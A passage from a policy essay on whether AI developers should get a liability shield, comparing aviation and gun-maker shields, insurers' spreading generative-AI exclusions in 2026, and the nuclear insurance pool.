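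The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once a plane was more than 18 years old, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer count on suing the maker. Businesses that deploy AI agents might respond in the same way. If a bank knew that it could not make the developer cover any of the losses its agent caused, it might restrict which files the agent could open.

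But the card printer could not have prevented the break-in by being more careful with the bank's agent. Congress recognized this difference in 1994 and let people who were not aboard the plane sue regardless of the plane's age. A similar exception in an AI shield would preserve the claims of strangers and limit only those of customers, but none of the AI proposals in Congress includes one.

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products. Victims can still sue if the gun had certain defects, if the dealer should have known the buyer was dangerous, or if the company knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued under the marketing exception, and Remington's insurers agreed in 2022 to pay $73 million, about nine years after the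 shooting. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit over guns that reached its drug cartels.

American gun production roughly tripled in the decade after the Act, but fear of new gun laws drove much of the demand, so the shield may have had little to do with it. It is also hard to tell whether, without the shield, gun makers would have sold safer products, such as guns that only the owner can fire. The Act does not create a compensation fund for victims, and the federal agency that oversees consumer product safety has no power over guns.

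Jenner & Block compared the White House's recommendation on misuse by third parties to the law that shields gun makers from liability. If Congress enacted a broad reading of that recommendation, AI developers would have a shield without the regulation or compensation that came with the nuclear and vaccine laws. In one respect, AI developers have a weaker case for a shield than gun makers do, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can monitor requests and block a user, while a gun maker cannot see or control a weapon after the sale.

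### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance and a fund like the nuclear one both depend on insurers being willing to sell the first layer of cover. In 2026 many were trying to avoid covering AI. In April, the Australian report *Silent alarm* (Insurance News, 2026) described insurers as moving to shut down their exposure to it. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, had made optional exclusions for generative AI available to them from January.

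By late August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, according to Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. No "admitted" product, one that a state-licensed insurer sells under state supervision, replaced the lost coverage. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most businesses had not checked their own.

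Many insurance policies still don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a report that found the market split, with no clear standard and a risk of disputed claims when a policy doesn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over new clauses that exclude AI too, at a time when AI drafts marketing materials and screens job applicants. Suppose a hardware store uses a chatbot to write a flyer that overstates how much weight a ladder can hold, and a customer falls. If the store's policy excludes harm "arising out of" AI, the insurer will blame the chatbot, and the store will answer that an employee approved the flyer.

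These reports mainly concern the businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it. If the bank's policy had such an exclusion, the bank would have to pay its $20 million share to the card printer out of its own funds. A bank could probably do that, but a small business in the same position might go bankrupt and leave the victim with nothing. A shield for developers would make this worse by pushing more claims onto the businesses that use AI just as they were losing their insurance.

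Insurers' growing use of exclusions does not prove that liability for AI is too high. Insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, whereas a fire usually damages one building. Either problem would make an insurer cautious even if courts were perfectly fair.

Nuclear accidents have been in the same position for decades. The Congressional Research Service notes that every American property and liability policy excludes them. A separate insurance pool covers the reactors instead, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* puts the average 2025 premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million. Insurers base that price on decades of operating records and regular inspections. An AI pool would need similar records and inspections before it could charge a careful developer less than a careless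 one, so a law that required insurance would work better if it also required incident reports and outside audits.
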